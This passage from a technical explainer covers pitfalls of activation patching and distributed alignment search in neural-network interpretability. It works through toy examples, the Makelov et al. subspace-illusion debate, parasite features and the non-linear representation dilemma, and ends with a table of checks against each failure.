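| Baseline with h₂ from the treatment | (1, 3, 1, 1) | −1 |
| Baseline with h₁ and h₂ from the treatment | (3, 3, 1, 1) | 1 |

Replacing h₂ alone reproduces the treatment's output, so h₂ seems to carry the whole effect, but replacing h₁ and h₂ together leaves the output unchanged. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models, but the example shows how a replacement can produce the predicted answer through the wrong mechanism.

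### Distance from natural activations

Suppose the natural values of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1. If the baseline gives (0, 1) and the treatment gives (1, 0), replacing the first neuron's baseline value with its treatment value gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex regions (those without dents or holes) that contain the result of every such replacement are boxes aligned with the neurons' axes. If the range of one neuron depends on the value of another, some replacements must leave the natural region.

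Grant and colleagues also measured the divergence in language models for three kinds of intervention: adding the average difference between two conditions, substituting an SAE's reconstruction for the original activation, and swapping subspaces learned with Boundless DAS. Only the last is activation patching in the narrow sense. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. As a baseline, they compared natural activations with other natural activations. The distances for all three interventions exceeded the baseline, but they stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid or the conclusions drawn from them wrong.

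Divergence from naturally occurring states is harmless if it doesn't affect anything later in the network. For a layer that computes weighted sums of its inputs, changes along directions in its null space don't affect those sums. Changes can also have no effect for other reasons. Suppose two features rise together, from (1, 1) on some inputs to (5, 5) on others, and later layers use only the sign of the second. Replacing the second feature's 5 with 1 gives (5, 1), which never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same because both values are positive.

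The harmful kind activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In one of their constructed networks, the answer is "A" if the sum of three units is above zero, and "B" otherwise:

- u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The average difference between the natural A states and the natural B states is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state should turn the answer into "A":

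| State | Values | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B state after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |

The answer changes as intended, but only because of u₃, which is zero on every natural input. The edit can also have effects that would not show up on a narrow set of prompts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, "C", which depends on u₃ and on a number from the context. The edited state gives "A" when that number is below 0.75, but at 0.9 it gives "C", which no natural state would give at 0.9.

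#### Keeping replaced states close to natural ones

One remedy adds a penalty to the training of distributed alignment search (DAS). Each replacement produces a new state that is supposed to have certain variable values. The method averages natural activations that have those values, and the penalty grows with the distance and the angle between the new state and this average.

On a task for a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). In a synthetic ten-class task, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced the distance along the relevant features from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. The subspaces found this way also worked better on classes absent from training. Across these runs, distance accounted for 73% of the variance in IIA on the new classes.

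The evidence for better transfer comes only from small synthetic networks. The penalty also discourages harmless divergence, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a small distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways. An average of natural states can be unnatural. In the network above, the average of the two A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which sets all three units to zero and gives the answer "B".

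### The subspace illusion

Replacing a value along a learned direction can also give misleading results. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show that such a direction can combine two unrelated directions and have an effect that neither has alone.

Suppose that a state has two coordinates. The first is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer uses it. The second determines the output, but it is 0 on every input. The treatment state is (1, 0), the baseline state is (−1, 0), and we replace the value along v = (1, 1)/√2:

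- v·h1 = 1/√2
- v·h0 = −1/√2
- new state = (−1, 0) + (2/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The output changes from 0 to 1, although both ordinary runs output 0.

| Replaced in the baseline run | New state | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Value along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Whole vector | (1, 0) | 0 |

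The inputs' activations differ along the first direction, and the second direction turns that difference into a change in the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant.

The illusion is harder to notice when the network does use the concept, but in a different direction from the one being replaced. A published example has three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals *x*. Suppose the baseline input is *x* = 1 and the replacement value comes from *x* = 5. Replacing h₃, which normally carries the input, gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Replacing the value along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 4 + 1 = 5. Both replacements have the predicted effect, but the second works through h₂, which is always 0 when the network runs normally.

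#### Why MLPs are vulnerable

An MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden neurons but its output has 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity have no effect on its output. Those dimensions can still reflect a concept, because the MLP's input comes from the residual stream, where earlier components may have written that concept. Makelov and colleagues argue that a misleading direction probably exists in every MLP that lies between a component that writes a feature to the stream and one that uses it.

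They tested this on the indirect object task, using pairs of prompts that differ only in which name comes first. Replacing the position signal should therefore make the model favour the wrong name. They used DAS to learn one direction in the hidden neurons of the layer-8 MLP, which contributes little to the known circuit, and another in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows the average share of the logit difference that each replacement removed. A value above 100% means that the model favours the wrong name on average.

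| Value replaced | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Null-space part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| Whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the part that cannot influence the output is removed, and replacing the whole MLP activation slightly *helps* the model. The direction in the stream has a similar effect in all three relevant rows. Every direction in the stream can affect some later layer, so for this column the researchers used the null space of the name movers' queries. The learned direction also resembles the one that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention (cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions).

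The test prompts had different names, objects, places and templates, so overfitting to particular prompts doesn't explain the MLP result. The most informative control replaced the MLP's weights with random ones. DAS could then find a direction with an even stronger effect, so finding such a direction is poor evidence that the trained MLP represents name position.

The team found the same pattern for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Intervening along directions in MLPs could change the city the model gave for a landmark, but not after the researchers removed the directions' null-space part. Meng and colleagues edit facts by changing an MLP's output weights. In layers 20 to 35, an intervention along one direction closely approximated these edits, and it too stopped working without its null-space part. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the edited layer stored the fact, which may explain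 why other researchers could edit facts in layers that didn't seem to hold them.

### The reply and the remaining dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of DAS's developers, reject the word "illusion". They argue that nothing keeps natural activations out of a layer's null space, so a good feature may well have a component there.

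They show this with the three-value network above, whose faithful feature, h₃, lies along (0, 0, 1). Removing the null-space part of this vector leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Replacing the value along the remaining vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5, so the test would reject the feature that Makelov and colleagues call faithful.

The figure of 1.8 depends on the vector's length, which is less than 1. If we rescale the vector to length 1, as a replacement along a direction requires, the output is 5. But the misleading direction then also gives 5, because this network's output responds to only one direction and both features have a part along it. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6, slightly better than the faithful one. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test fails in this network. The test is more informative for an MLP in GPT-2 small, where the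 parts that remain can point in many different directions.

Both groups also point out that there is more than one correct way to describe how the toy network copies its input. In one description, which rotates the hidden values, the misleading direction plays the role of h₃. Makelov and colleagues reply that a similar rotation in a real model would have to mix the activations of different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream, which would make the explanation worse.

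Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. The MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which they consider a null result. They argue that removing 46.7% of the logit difference may not mean much, because a nearly undecided model could lose half of a tiny preference without behaving differently. This is a fair caution about the measure, but the average logit difference here was about 3.5, so the direction removed roughly 1.6. Makelov and colleagues add that several components often share a signal, and three with effects of this size would change the answer.

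The criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. The experiment fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that only has to change one answer into another may not show anything about how the model recalls facts in general.

The two groups agree on much of the data but disagree about what the MLP direction means. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name-position experiment, they reached an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. Either the MLP plays no real part in the task, or it contains two subspaces that carry the position signal and cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues prefer the first explanation because it would be surprising if every MLP along the route contained two subspaces that cancel so precisely. For measuring mediation, the result of replacing the whole MLP activation matters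 more than which explanation is right, because on these prompts the MLP as a whole doesn't carry the signal that the learned direction seems to carry.

### Linking two features that the model uses separately

A direction can be misleading even if it has no disconnected part. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that chooses between "is" and "are" using a direction that separates singular subjects from plural ones. Another direction in the same state separates men from women. A learned direction between these two can make the subject's gender appear to control the verb.

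Suppose that the gender coordinate is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the number coordinate is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man next to the counter" gives the state (−2, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (2, −1). Replacing the first state's value along (1, 1)/√2 with the second's adds (2, 2), which gives (0, 1). The model now predicts "are", although both sentences require "is".

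On ordinary inputs, the model uses the first coordinate to choose "he" or "she" and the second to choose the verb, so removing the null-space part may not expose the problem. Replacing the whole vector does expose it here, because the result is the ordinary "woman" state and the model predicts "is". Sutter, Yao and colleagues report that DAS, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations, found features of this kind in trained models on both agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

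### When the feature map can fit anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any invertible function can take the place of the rotation that DAS learns. They prove that such a function can then match *any* algorithm for a task to *any* network that solves it, with an IIA of 100%. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
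- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation exists that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Under the second assumption, the activations still identify the input, so a flexible enough function can compute what the algorithm would do. Under the third, there is always an activation that makes the network give that answer, and the function can output it. The function can thus act as a lookup table, in which case the match between the network and the algorithm reflects the function's flexibility instead of the network's mechanism. Sutter, Minder and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, the second assumption almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights. The third can fail in theory, but they cite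 evidence that language models can produce all their outputs in practice.

The experiments used reversible neural networks as the flexible functions. On the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects match, rotations worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones. With the flexible functions, two of the three algorithms tested fitted almost perfectly in every layer, so the results no longer indicated which layer held the variables. IIA exceeded 80% even in networks with random weights. For the third algorithm, IIA stayed at about 50%, probably because the functions were still too small.

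They then tried the indirect object task on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the algorithm could be fitted to all of them, and the fit was perfect when the weights were random. The proof assumes that the network solves the task, so the problem extends beyond the cases it covers.

#### Linearity and generalisation

One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) with rotations rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas IIA with the most flexible function was almost 100% throughout. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, note that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although some linear features need several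 dimensions.

Restricting the search to linear representations helps, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use non-linear representations, which a linear search would miss. Rotations also sometimes reached a higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. The gender example shows that even a single direction can give misleading results.

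The other reply is that the theorem guarantees only that a suitable function exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing, IIA on the test prompts was low. But the functions did generalise to new prompts built from familiar names, even in random networks. An ordinary split of the data is therefore too easy a test, and the held-out prompts should contain new names, objects and templates.

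### Checks for each failure

No single check detects all these cases. The misleading MLP direction in GPT-2 worked on new names and templates, so testing on held-out prompts alone would not have revealed the problem. The null-space test revealed it, but that test can miss a direction that links two features the model uses.

| Possible failure | Symptom | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The replacement activates a hidden pathway | The new state is unusually far from natural ones, or units become active that are otherwise silent | Measure the distance, with natural activations as a baseline, then move the state to the nearest natural region and see whether the effect remains |
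| The direction combines a disconnected part with a dormant one | The direction has a large effect, but the whole vector has little or none | Remove the null-space part, rescale the rest to length 1 and repeat the replacement |
| The search links unrelated features | It succeeds equally well for a relation that the model shouldn't have | Learn control features of the same size for false rules, such as gender controlling the verb |
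| The map has memorised its training data | IIA falls on unfamiliar material | Test on held-out prompts with new names, objects and templates |
| The map does the task itself | IIA exceeds the model's own accuracy | Repeat the whole search on a randomly initialised network |

Grant and colleagues suggest a practical version of the distance check. They take the natural activations nearest to the new state and find the few directions in which these vary most. They then split the new state into a part that these directions capture and a remainder. If adding the remainder to natural activations leaves the output unchanged, the divergence is probably harmless. The test can't rule out a change that appears only in other contexts, so repeating the replacement in varied prompts is worthwhile.

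The random-network check can also target one component. Makelov and colleagues randomised only the MLP and left the rest of GPT-2 intact, which showed that the signal could come from the surrounding model. Randomising the whole network would have tested only whether the search can create the behaviour without any learned structure.
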